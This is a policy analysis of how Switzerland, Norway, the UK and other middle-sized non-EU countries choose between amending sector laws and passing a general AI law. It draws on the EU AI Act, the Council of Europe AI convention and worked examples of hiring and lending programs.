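# How middle-sized countries outside the EU choose between adapting sector laws and passing a general AI law

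## Two ways to regulate AI and where six countries stand

AI regulation is the law and official advice that govern how organisations build, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI). Much of it is older than the technology. An employer that rejects applicants for being women breaks equality law, whether a manager or a computer program drew up the shortlist. Lawyers call such rules technology-neutral because they apply regardless of the tool used. Data protection law and criminal law mostly work the same way. Since the early 2020s, governments have argued about what, if anything, to add.

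Governments can regulate AI in two basic ways. Under sectoral adaptation, a government amends or reinterprets the laws of each field, such as medicine, finance or transport, and leaves that field's regulator to enforce them. A horizontal AI law is one statute that applies to AI across all sectors. The European Union (EU) passed a horizontal law, the EU AI Act, in 2024, and other governments now compare their plans with it. Among the six countries, all outside the EU, Norway intends to adopt a law in line with the Act, while Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Canada and Japan have each taken their own approach.

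### One hiring tool under each approach

Suppose a software company sells a bank a program that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, and the bank uses it to decide whom to interview. The software company is the developer (the Act calls it the "provider"). The bank is the deployer because it uses the program in its own work. The developer trained the program on records of past hires, most of them men, and the program ranks women lower.

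Under sectoral adaptation, no statute needs to mention AI. Equality law already forbids the bank to disadvantage women, and data protection law limits what it may do with the applications. If a rejected candidate complains, a court or an equality body examines what the bank did. If regulators find a gap, the legislature amends the law of that field, for instance by changing employment law so that employers must tell applicants when a program ranks them. This approach needs little new legislation, and the people enforcing the rules know the field. But most of the duties fall on the bank, which may not know how the developer trained the program, while the developer may not answer to any regulator. The candidate also has to suspect that something went wrong before anyone investigates.

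Under a horizontal law, the legislature decides in advance that hiring is a sensitive use of AI. The EU's AI Act lists recruitment as high-risk, alongside health, education and the courts, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026), a Norwegian news report. The developer must test and document the program whether or not a candidate complains. Similar duties apply to a program that grades exams. The drawbacks are that the law needs a definition of AI that works for every use, the authority must be able to judge both hiring and medical software, and a bank answers to two sets of supervisors.

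Countries are deciding whether to add a horizontal law to their older rules, which stay in force either way. A bank in Germany, for example, still has to obey equality and data protection law after the Act applies to its hiring tool. Norway currently has only the older rules because its AI law is late. Its digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, told the news agency NTB that this does not leave AI unregulated, since data protection, criminal and copyright law all still apply.

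### Mixed forms

Few governments choose either approach in its pure form. Three combinations recur, and the hiring tool would fare differently under each.

Switzerland is preparing a narrow general AI law along with amendments to sector laws. In October 2026 its government, the Federal Council, took note of an interim report on the work. According to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung*, the general rules will cover only matters that touch fundamental rights, such as data protection, transparency and non-discrimination. Other changes will go into sector laws as far as possible, supplemented by non-binding industry standards, guidelines and voluntary commitments. For example, the general law might give a rejected job candidate a right to an explanation, while rules specific to recruitment would go into employment law.

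A second form is a coordinating law without penalties, and Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is the clearest case. It commits the government to a national AI plan and obliges businesses to cooperate with official measures. Ministries can, for example, investigate a harmful hiring tool and advise the company that made it, but any punishment has to come from another law.

The third form leaves ordinary uses to sector law and creates new powers over only the strongest models. A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many different tasks and that companies build into many products; a frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. The UK's Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the few companies at this frontier in its 2024 manifesto and won the election, but the government has not introduced that legislation, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members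 of Parliament. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The list outlines what a frontier law would contain, including a legal power to examine models, independent checks on developers' safety claims, compulsory reports of incidents and a power to halt deployment. These measures would not help the job candidate much, because a frontier law would cover any frontier model underneath the hiring tool but leave the hiring to equality law.

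Countries can also use more than one of these forms. The committee wants to combine targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, and considers none of them sufficient alone. This is a fair view, but it doesn't help a government with little legislative time decide which to pass first.

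### The EU AI Act

The Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, and the duties grow with the level.

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans these uses outright. Examples are social scoring, the manipulation of vulnerable groups and, with some exceptions for the police, real-time face recognition in public places.
- **High risk.** These uses are legal under strict requirements for testing, documentation, supervision and follow-up. The hiring tool belongs here.
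- **Limited risk.** Companies must be open about the use of AI. A chatbot's users have to know that they are dealing with a machine.
- **Minimal risk.** The Act adds no specific duties for things like spell checkers, photo filters and AI in games.

The EU is phasing these rules in until August 2028. The first bans took effect in February 2025, and the transparency duties, including the labelling of deepfakes, followed on 2 August 2026. Amendments in 2026 changed parts of the scheme. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU. Norwegian companies, for example, have to follow it when their AI systems are for use in the EU, according to Digi.no.

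The EU AI Act's four risk levels are based on how AI is used. General-purpose models fit them badly because the same model can write a birthday poem and rank job applicants. The Act therefore covers these models in a separate chapter, which places duties on the developer regardless of how customers use the model. A country that copies the four levels without that chapter leaves out those duties.

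### The Council of Europe AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The treaty requires each party to make sure, through its own law and institutions, that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it places no direct duties on software companies.

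The treaty's obligations are broad. Each party must have measures on equality, privacy, accountability and transparency, including ways to identify AI-generated content. It must also have measures to assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, with testing before first use where appropriate, and must consider whether some uses call for a ban or a moratorium. The articles on remedies are more concrete. When a system could significantly affect human rights, the people affected must have enough information to contest decisions made with it and be able to complain to a competent authority. Parties must also name one or more independent bodies to oversee compliance and give them adequate powers, expertise and resources. The treaty does not cover national defence, or research on systems not yet available for use unless testing them could interfere with rights. Parties also need not apply it to activities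 that protect their national security.

The convention treats private companies more loosely than public authorities. It applies in full if a city council, or a contractor acting on the council's behalf, uses the hiring tool. If a bank uses it, the state must "address risks and impacts" but may choose how. The state can apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which. Norway declared at signature that it would apply the principles and obligations to private actors. The EU declared that it would do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures.

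Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the available negotiating documents and concluded that the talks lowered the concrete level of protection. The treaty's wording supports this in places, since "as appropriate" qualifies several duties, including the duty to promote reliable AI systems. The same looseness makes the treaty usable for countries with very different legal systems. It permits "specific or horizontal measures" and repeatedly tells parties to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state can point to laws it already has. Ratifying the convention therefore does not require a general AI law. Existing law is most likely to fall short on documentation, risk assessment and the oversight body, so a government that wants to ratify should check those first.

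As of late October 2026, five of the six countries have signed the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, and none has ratified it. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, the UK and Norway signed in September 2024, Canada and Japan in February 2025, and Switzerland in March 2025. Singapore has not signed and, going by the list of participants on alainberset.ch, the website of the Council of Europe's secretary general, did not take part in the negotiations. It could join only by invitation, after the treaty enters into force and with the unanimous consent of the parties.

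The treaty may take a while to enter into force, because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, and the EU was still the only party in October. The EU is not a member state, so the treaty needs four more ratifications, including at least three from members. Switzerland, Norway and the UK are all members and could provide those three.

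### Why the decision differs for middle-sized states

The EU, the United States and China can each expect developers to accept demanding rules in order to sell in their markets. None of the six countries has that leverage. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that firms based in the US and China build most of the strongest models, beyond the reach of UK jurisdiction. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and no government can recall them after that.

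On 6 December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law to regulate frontier AI because the UK might lose access to the models, Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Officials also worry that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models with the developers' voluntary cooperation, could lose its early access to American systems if the UK created a new regulator. In *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Corbett (2026) quotes Reynolds as adding that it is "not as easy" as passing a law.

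The fear is reasonable for a law that makes developers submit their models for testing before releasing them anywhere. It is much less reasonable for a law about AI sold or used inside the country. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replies that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. A bank in London cannot leave British jurisdiction to escape a rule about hiring tools. Whether a developer would leave depends on the size of the market it would lose, which is about 450 million people in the EU and fewer than six million in Norway.

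The UK government has itself turned to legislation. On 12 October the AI minister promised in a statement to Parliament to consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services from new AI threats (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A week later the government tabled an amendment which, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, is meant to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent a repeat. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the same clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. The two descriptions are compatible, and how far the power goes in practice will depend heavily on forthcoming secondary legislation.

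Trade gives countries a reason to match the EU's rules. A Norwegian or Swiss developer that sells hiring software in the EU must meet those rules whatever its own parliament does. A different domestic law would give it a second set of requirements, while an identical one would give its home customers the same protection at little extra cost to the developer. For a company that sells only at home, however, every duty would be new. Interoperability is the degree to which complying with one country's rules also satisfies another's, and smaller exporters have more reason to care about it than the EU does.

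The UK has unusually many technical staff, with more than 100 specialists at the AI Security Institute by Narayan's count, but the institute is not a regulator and cannot compel anyone. Budgets elsewhere are modest. Swiss IT Magazine reported in September 2026 that the Swiss federal administration had two million francs for its AI strategy measures and had dropped two of the measures for lack of money. That budget is not for supervising companies, but it gives a sense of the scale on which a small state works.

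### Where the six countries stand

| Country | Main instrument | Does it bind? | Next formal step | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Existing law; a narrow general law and sector amendments in preparation | Existing law does; the new voluntary measures do not | Public consultation on the binding part, spring 2027 | Swiss IT Magazine, October 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Existing law under sector regulators; voluntary testing of frontier models | Existing law does; the testing does not | Consultation and secondary legislation under the AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Telecompaper, October 2026; Constantin, December 2026 |
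| Norway | Technology-neutral law; a draft law in line with the EU AI Act | Existing law does; the draft does not yet | Bill to parliament planned for spring 2027, after a further consultation in autumn 2026 | Digi.no, August 2026 |
| Singapore | Guidance (official codes and frameworks) on top of sector law | Sector law does; the guidance does not | None open under the convention until it enters into force | Domestic position: January 2026; treaty: October 2026 |
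| Canada | Existing privacy, human rights and sector law, after a general AI bill lapsed in January 2025 | Existing law does; a 2023 code on generative AI is voluntary | Ratification of the convention | Domestic position: 2025; treaty: October 2026 |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act of 2025, with guidance and existing law | The Act does, without penalties | Ratification of the convention | Domestic position: December 2025; treaty: October 2026 |

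The domestic entries for Singapore, Canada and Japan are the oldest in the table, and any bill introduced since those dates would change them. Norway's timetable could slip again because it depends on negotiations with the EU about the European Economic Area (EEA), through which Norway takes part in the EU's single market. In the UK, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows ministers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but Rough found in October that they had made none.

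### Five questions for a government

A government choosing between these instruments has five questions to answer, and the order matters because each answer narrows the next.

1. **What does existing law already cover?** For the hiring tool the answer may be nearly everything except the developer. Without this check, a government cannot tell a gap in the law from a failure to enforce it.
2. **How much choice do the EU market and treaties leave?** Norway's EEA membership leaves it far less room than Singapore has.
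3. **Can the regulators do the work?** A duty that nobody has the staff or legal powers to enforce is close to guidance, whatever the statute calls it.
4. **Which instrument should it draft?** The candidates are sector amendments, a cross-cutting law with binding duties, a cross-cutting law without penalties, and new powers added to a sectoral system.
5. **How will the chosen instrument cover general-purpose models?** They belong to no sector, and for these six countries the developer is usually abroad.

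## Checking what existing law already covers: Switzerland

A government can't tell whether it needs new AI rules until it knows what its existing laws cover. Officials find out through a legal stocktaking, which compares uses of AI with the laws in force. Switzerland's Federal Council ordered a stocktaking in November 2023 and published it in February 2025. In October 2026 it took note of a new survey of every federal office.

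### The method

A stocktaking has four steps.

1. Officials list the uses of AI in each field and note who builds the system, who uses it and whom the result affects.
2. For each use they look up every rule that applies, including general ones such as data protection and contract law.
3. They mark what the rules miss. A gap is a harm for which the affected person has no claim and no authority has a power. If a good rule exists but nobody enforces it, a new statute won't help.
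4. They sort the gaps by asking whether each one is peculiar to a single field or turns up in all of them.

The fourth step helps identify the right legal instrument, which is a change to medical law if a gap appears only in medicine, or a general rule if the same gap recurs in banking, hiring and housing.

The second step usually turns up plenty of law in Switzerland because most Swiss law is technology-neutral, as Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025) notes. The business federation economiesuisse welcomed the government's plans in *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat*, arguing that existing statutes can already deal with many AI questions. It quoted the stocktaking, which calls these rules a stable foundation in principle.

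A law can apply to AI without doing enough about it. Under civil liability law, for example, someone harmed by an AI system has to identify a person or company whose conduct caused the harm. That is hard when a bank, a software company and a data supplier each contributed to the system.

### A refused loan, step by step

Suppose a woman in Zurich applies online for a consumer loan of 20,000 francs. A program scores her application and refuses it within seconds, without any employee looking at it. The bank bought the program from a developer abroad. The use, the deployer and the affected person are clear, which completes the first step. The table covers the second and third steps.

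| Question | Swiss rule that applies | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Does she learn that a program decided? | The Federal Act on Data Protection obliges the bank to tell her about a decision that rests entirely on automated processing and affects her considerably | The duty lapses if an employee genuinely takes part in the decision, or if she explicitly agreed to automation |
| Can she contest the refusal? | Under the same act she can give her view, ask for a person to review the decision and ask about the logic behind it | The reviewer may confirm the refusal, because nobody has a right to a loan |
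| Did the bank assess her finances properly? | The Consumer Credit Act obliges lenders to check that a borrower can repay, and a lender that seriously neglects this can lose the money it lent | The check protects people from loans they can't afford, and does not help those whom a bank wrongly turns away |
| Did the program disadvantage her as a woman? | The Criminal Code punishes refusing a public service on grounds of race, ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation | Sex is not on that list, the offence requires intent, and the Gender Equality Act covers only employment |
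| Can she claim against the developer? | The Product Liability Act covers injury and damage to private property | A refused loan causes neither |

The gap in the Consumer Credit Act affects only lending. If parliament thinks banks wrongly refuse credit to too many people, it can amend that act without changing the rules for anyone else.

The gap about notice exists in many fields, since insurers and landlords can also avoid giving notice by keeping an employee in the process or putting a consent box in the application form. A general rule makes sense here, but it could go in the Federal Act on Data Protection, which already applies across all sectors, rather than in an AI law. One amendment to that act would cover loans, insurance and rental applications. A stocktaking that sorts gaps only into "sector" and "AI law" would leave out this option, which often takes the least effort.

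The discrimination gap is more awkward because it is older than AI. If a loan officer turned the woman down for being a woman, she would have the same trouble finding a statute to rely on. She could sue under the Civil Code's general protection of personality, but she might lose. A stocktaking can reveal this problem, but the legislature has to decide whether to protect people more from a biased program than from a biased clerk, or to extend equality law to private services generally. The second option is a much bigger political project than an AI bill.

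Enforcement is a separate weakness. The federal data protection commissioner can investigate the bank and order it to change its processing, but cannot fine it. Wilfully failing to inform people can lead to a criminal fine of up to 250,000 francs, which falls mainly on the responsible individual. A government that read the data protection act without checking how often anyone uses these powers might overestimate how well the applicant was protected.

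### What the Federal Council compared in February 2025

The Federal Council assigned the review to the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM, or BAKOM in German) and the foreign ministry's Europe division. BAKOM's *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* lists the four analyses on which the review rests. One covers the rules in 20 other countries. A legal analysis compares selected areas of Swiss law with the Council of Europe AI convention and the EU AI Act. A third analysis collects existing and planned changes to federal law by sector. The fourth assesses economic and European policy issues, including Swiss product trade with the EU.

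The sectoral analysis produced the most useful finding for the fourth step of the method. Officials found that BAKOM's varied sectors face similar problems with opaque or untraceable decisions, data protection, and discrimination. The weight of each problem differs by sector because sectors have their own priorities.

This finding supports both a general law and sector laws. Similar problems arise in every field, which is a reason to write one general rule. But their importance varies, so there is also reason to let each field work out the detail. An explanation that satisfies a loan applicant, for example, may be useless to a surgeon.

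The Federal Council had three options in front of it.

- It could carry on regulating topic by topic. The English version of the overview by the Swiss Federal Administration concedes that cross-sectoral challenges would then have "no coordinated regulatory approach at federal level" beyond the usual consultations between offices.
- It could ratify the convention, with either a minimal or an extensive implementation in Swiss law.
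- It could ratify the convention and also adopt comprehensive product rules in line with the EU AI Act. PPC Land's *Switzerland releases AI regulation report with three governance approaches* sets out the second and third options in these terms.

The three options would have very different effects on the applicant who was refused a loan. Under the first, she keeps the rights in the table until an office proposes a change. Under the second, her position depends heavily on how fully Switzerland implements the convention, because it leaves states a choice about private companies such as banks. The third would help her most directly against the developer, since the EU AI Act treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk and requires the developer to test and document the program.

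On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council chose the second option. Its three stated aims were to strengthen Switzerland as a place for innovation, to safeguard fundamental rights, including economic freedom, and to increase public trust in AI. Albert Rösti, the federal councillor whose department includes OFCOM, signed the convention in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025, according to Burkhalter's *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*. Signing commits Switzerland to little until it ratifies the convention. Ratification first requires a public consultation and parliament's approval, according to Mondaq's *Switzerland outlines regulatory approach to artificial intelligence*.

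Business welcomed the Federal Council's preference for amending sector laws, and the business federation economiesuisse called it far-sighted. *Schweizer KI-Regulierung nimmt Form an* (2025), a client briefing from the Swiss law firm Wenger Vieli, describes sector amendments and non-binding measures as the main parts of the approach. But opaque decisions, data protection and discrimination raise problems in every sector, so sector amendments don't remove the need for some general law.

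According to CMS's *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention*, another law firm's analysis, the new rules will apply mainly to federal authorities, and the cantons will have to implement the convention in their own areas of responsibility. Cantons run the police, the schools and most public hospitals, so rules for AI systems that predict burglaries or grade pupils fall to up to 26 legislatures. A review of federal law alone therefore misses much of the state activity that the convention covers most strictly.

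### The interim report of October 2026

Since the decision, work has continued on both binding law and voluntary measures. The Federal Department of Justice and Police is drafting the law with OFCOM and the foreign ministry. OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists five subjects for the draft: transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The sectoral analysis had found problems with the first three in every sector. The last two would give the draft some of the procedures of a horizontal AI law, even though the government doesn't call it one.

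Much depends on drafting choices not yet made. Mondaq reports that Switzerland will weigh state supervision against co-regulation, in which industry supervises itself under government oversight. A risk assessment required only of federal offices would not apply to the bank. CMS expects cross-sector rules in areas such as data protection, employment and liability law. It adds that, according to the stocktaking, employment law might be adjusted over time because hiring and monitoring software raises problems of transparency and discrimination.

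The draft is late. The Swiss Federal Chancellery had announced that consultation would start by the end of 2026, but OFCOM now gives spring 2027. A Swiss consultation normally lasts at least three months. The Federal Council then revises the bill, both chambers of parliament debate it, and opponents can force a popular vote by collecting 50,000 signatures. The binding rules will probably not apply before 2029. Until then, voluntary measures have to fill any gaps the stocktaking found.

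#### The survey of federal offices

One of the two documents that OFCOM published on 28 October is a report based on a survey of all federal offices. It outlines current and planned measures in sectors such as transport, energy, health and media. According to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026), the inventory should also show where authorities work with AI and where the risks lie.

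A survey of measures records what offices are doing, but it can miss problems they haven't noticed. If a field has no planned measures, its existing laws may be good enough, or the responsible office may not have thought about AI. The answer can differ widely between fields.

**Transport** is the furthest along. Since March 2025 an ordinance has allowed drivers to take their hands off the wheel on motorways when an approved system is driving, and cantons can approve routes for driverless vehicles. The old traffic law was written for human drivers, so the ordinance closed a clear gap with a rule for that sector alone.

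In **finance**, Switzerland has relied on supervision. The financial regulator, FINMA, published guidance in December 2024 on how banks and insurers should manage the risks of AI. The guidance applies existing risk-management duties and gives the loan applicant no new legal claim.

Switzerland is preparing a separate law for **online platforms**. After a consultation, the Federal Council wants to make large platforms assess their risks and to ban advertising based on profiling, partly to protect minors, as ICTjournal's *Réseaux sociaux* (2026) reports. Although the bill is not an AI law, it would regulate one of the most common uses of AI, because platforms use machine learning to choose advertisements and posts.

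In **media**, the sector method failed, at least at first. In June 2025, four months after the stocktaking appeared, the Federal Council presented a bill to make technology giants pay for journalistic content. Parliament thought the bill didn't address AI enough. Both chambers sent it back so that the government could examine how AI affects search engines, platforms and payment for journalism, according to Netzwoche's *Parlament will KI-Anbieter in die Pflicht nehmen* (2025, since updated). Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament considers adding AI apps to media copyright bill* (2026) dates this step to June 2026. The drafters had access to the stocktaking, and any publisher could have raised the subject. The sector route did correct the mistake, because parliament noticed it when reviewing the bill, but the correction took about a year.

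#### The guide to voluntary codes

OFCOM's other document is a guide for associations and companies that want to write their own AI code of conduct. It offers text modules at three levels of detail and suggests a process for drawing up a commitment. A small trade association could adopt a page of principles, while a banking association could use the most detailed modules and specify when a customer may ask for a human decision.

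The Swiss media industry adopted its own AI code before the guide came out. Sperlich's *Swiss media industry adopts AI code* reports that the publishers' association VSM wrote the code with the public broadcaster SRG SSR and the news agency Keystone-SDA, and describes its rules as binding. Swissinfo's *Swiss media adopts AI code of conduct* reports that the industry based the code on the Council of Europe convention, so one sector has started to apply the treaty before the state has ratified it.

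Codes like this can help quickly in a field such as news, where a few organisations set the standard and depend on their reputation. They are less promising in consumer lending, because the lender most likely to use a crude scoring program has the least reason to sign. The guide also creates no duty, so if a bank ignores its own code, the refused applicant still has only the rights in the table.

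### The dispute over severe risks

Most of the Swiss work deals with harms to individuals, such as unfair decisions and misuse of personal data. The debate about what very capable AI systems could do to whole societies has taken place mainly in foreign policy, because Switzerland will host the next global AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

Rösti set out the government's preference on 8 July 2026, saying that international governance of AI is a good thing if it is "minimal" (Swissinfo, *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister*, 2026). This matches the domestic plan, in which general law covers a few subjects and softer measures cover the rest. OFCOM argues that this combination gives a firmer legal framework while allowing for AI's rapid development and potential. A detailed statute could be out of date before it takes effect, and the Swiss timetable makes that a realistic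 concern.

Members of every parliamentary group in the National Council, parliament's larger chamber, pushed back in the autumn. They asked the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the Geneva summit, according to Schurter (2026) in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*. The groups range from the Greens to Rösti's own Swiss People's Party.

Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat from Schaffhausen, turned the demand into a motion with 14 co-signatories. It asks the Federal Council to use the summit to start a process towards a binding international treaty, as ambitious as possible, to control severe risks from especially capable AI. *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (Inside IT, 2026) reports that the Federal Council rejected the motion in November, though it partly shares the concern. But parliament decides on motions, and the Federal Council has to act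 on any that both chambers adopt.

Parliament also faces pressure from the other direction. Nearly 30 members of its two chambers have formed a group, active from the winter session of 2026, to promote good conditions for innovation and the responsible use of AI, according to ICTjournal's *Un nouveau groupe parlementaire veut renforcer la place suisse de l’IA* (2026).

Neither camp proposes that Switzerland regulate the strongest models alone, and both expect the answer to come from international rules. They disagree about how binding those rules should be. The motion's supporters have a good point about consistency. If the government keeps domestic rules light because developers are abroad, then a strong treaty is the obvious way to regulate them, and a minimal one leaves nobody in charge. Opponents reasonably worry that a host insisting on a binding treaty from the start may find it harder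 to persuade reluctant governments to negotiate, though this concern about tactics is no reason to think the risks are small.

### Can a sector survey find a risk that belongs to no sector?

The method asks each office about its own field, so its success depends on how a risk is spread. Three cases give different results.

A survey of individual sectors can detect problems that all of them share. If health, transport and finance officials all report opaque decisions, for example, comparing their answers shows the pattern. BAKOM's sectoral analysis identified problems with transparency, data protection and discrimination this way.

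Suppose ten banks, four insurers and several landlords use programs built on the same general-purpose model. After the developer updates it, the model starts giving lower scores to people with foreign surnames. Each organisation sees a slight change in its own numbers. The financial regulator might notice a trend among banks, but nobody compares banks with landlords. The survey is weak here because it lists uses by field and doesn't record shared suppliers. The data protection commissioner, who works across fields, is the authority most likely to catch the problem.

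The hardest case for the survey is a model that makes attacks on computer networks much easier. The health office would list hospital systems, the energy office would list the grid, and each might propose better protection for its own field. Neither would list the model, because no federal office is responsible for what a foreign developer's model can do.

Besides reviewing individual sectors, the Swiss stocktaking included a legal analysis that compared Swiss law with the EU AI Act, which has a chapter on general-purpose models. Officials therefore had a set of rules for model developers to consider, and the Federal Council decided against the option that would have followed the Act, so the omission of general-purpose models looks more like a choice than an oversight. A country that surveyed its sectors without comparing its law with foreign law would lack this safeguard against overlooking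 them.

Switzerland does recognise cybersecurity as a problem common to all fields, and plans a general law for it. Parliament had passed separate motions on product checks, on protecting important digital data, and on hosting and cloud providers, all of which would have required changes to the same statute. On 25 September 2026 the government decided to combine them in one cybersecurity law, with a draft due by June 2027. Rules for telecommunications and electricity will stay, and the new law will add duties that the fields have in common. The Swiss Federal Council's *Le Conseil fédéral veut créer une loi sur la cybersécurité* (2026) gives as a reason that parliament will need to amend one act instead of several when technology or EU law changes.

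The same reasoning would fit AI, which changes at least as fast. But cybersecurity had an office whose job covered the whole problem, the Federal Office for Cybersecurity, which was working on all three motions and could see that they overlapped. AI has no equivalent, since OFCOM coordinates the AI work but doesn't supervise developers.

The cybersecurity law will not close the gap either. It will set binding requirements for those who make, import or sell software and hardware, and ban the distribution of unsafe products. An AI model sold as software might well count as a product. But a model that helps a criminal write an attack can itself be secure, so it would pass a check for weaknesses.

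A government can fix most of this by adding two steps to the method. It can list the main models and their developers alongside the uses, and ask who has the power to demand information from each developer. It can also start some entries from a harm, such as a simultaneous failure at several banks, and ask which office would learn of it first and what that office could order. If the answer is nobody, the gap belongs to no sector and the survey of sectors would have missed it. In Switzerland, the consultation in spring 2027 can help find such gaps, because cantons, researchers and any member of the public may reply and name risks that no federal office reported.

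## Working out how much choice the EU leaves: Norway

Norway had much less to decide than Switzerland, which could choose between three options after its stocktaking. Under the Agreement on the European Economic Area (EEA), in force since 1994, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein adopt the EU laws that govern the single market, including the AI Act. Norway can negotiate over how the Act fits its institutions, and some articles allow national choices, but refusing the Act would put part of the agreement at risk.

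The other five countries have no such obligation, but each needs to know what a law that differs from the Act would cost its exporters.

### How an EU act becomes Norwegian law

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, but in Norway it has no legal force until the authorities have taken it through four stages.

Officials first decide whether the act concerns the single market. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, did not mark its AI proposal as relevant to the EEA. The Council, where the member governments sit, marked it as relevant in December 2022, and a Norwegian working group agreed in autumn 2023. A December 2024 note from the digitalisation ministry, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, gives this history. Police cooperation, border control and foreign and security policy lie outside the EEA Agreement,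 so the ministry regards the Act's law enforcement provisions as outside it too, at least as a starting point.

The EU and the three countries then negotiate adaptations, which change how the act works for states outside the EU's institutions. According to the same note, Norway has to adopt the regulation as it stands, apart from those adaptations.

The EEA Joint Committee, in which both sides sit, then adopts a decision adding the act to the agreement. Norway will make this decision conditional on its parliament's consent because the AI Act requires new legislation and money.

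Finally, Norway makes the regulation part of its national law through a statute or a national regulation, as the Norwegian Medical Association (Legeforeningen) explained in a letter to its committees about the draft AI law.

The procedure takes much longer for some laws than for others. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply in the EU in May 2018 and in Norway that July. But the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, was still not part of Norwegian law when Nkom, the communications regulator, published *Internet in Norway 2026* (2026). The delay to the AI Act is therefore not a sign that Norway is especially reluctant about AI.

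### The draft law and its delay

The government sent out a draft AI law for consultation on 30 June 2025, with replies due by the end of September. It planned for the law to take effect in late summer 2026. It received close to 150 replies, according to *The EU AI Act*, a guide for asset managers by the Norwegian law firm BAHR. The consultation also asked whether Norway should ratify the Council of Europe AI convention. Norway's national human rights institution (NIM) supported both the law and ratification in *Ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025).

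Much of the disagreement concerned the few choices Norway has left. Article 5(5) lets countries set stricter limits than the Act does on remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. The Norwegian Consumer Council asked for a general ban, especially on commercial use (Forbrukerrådet, 2025). The data protection authority also wanted a national ban, and it recommended adopting the parts of the Act that fall outside the EEA Agreement so that people would have equal protection throughout (MLex, *Norway’s DPA proposes stronger safeguards in AI Law, ban on biometric recognition*, 2025). The Act also allows national laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI. Norway could therefore add duties for employers that use AI to rank job applicants, but it could not remove the developer's duty to test the system.

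The government missed its target date. Digi.no reported in August 2026 that parliament's information service still found it unclear when the Act would enter the EEA Agreement. With the bill now due in spring 2027, BAHR considers the law unlikely to take effect before the middle of that year. The ministry had not set a date when it updated its note in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* on 12 November.

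Meanwhile, the EU changed the Act that Norway was preparing to adopt. On 30 October 2026 the government opened another consultation, on the amendments. *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026) reports that Torgeir Micaelsen, now the digitalisation minister, said the amendments would give businesses simpler requirements and more chances to test new products. Teige also objects on democratic grounds that Norway had no vote on these rules. Norway sends experts to discussions while the EU drafts its laws, but its government has no seat when the Council decides.

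### What the EU changed in 2026

The Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025 as part of a "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify several digital laws. The final text, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. Companies could not prepare properly because the technical standards, official guidance and national supervision were all late. Teige reports that the Norwegian consultation paper acknowledges this, and *AI-omnibus*, a summary by the Danish business federation Dansk Industri, gives the same reason for the delay.

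| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, exams and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

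Some duties also became lighter. Small companies may file simpler technical documents, and the Act's quality management requirements now depend on company size. If a product needs both an AI check and a safety check, its maker can submit one application for both, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a commentary by the policy scholar Philip Haynes. Companies must still help their staff learn about AI but do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

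Commentators disagree about how much the amendments change. Lov&Data (2026), a Norwegian law journal, describes the wider package as a marked change of course, although the Commission presents it as a series of technical changes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only delay its requirements. She is largely right about the hiring tool. BAHR notes that the list of high-risk activities is unchanged, so the developer faces much the same work 16 months later. The amendments change a little more for products, because AI that only adds convenience or improves quality control no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone.

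### Who would use the Commission's powers in Norway?

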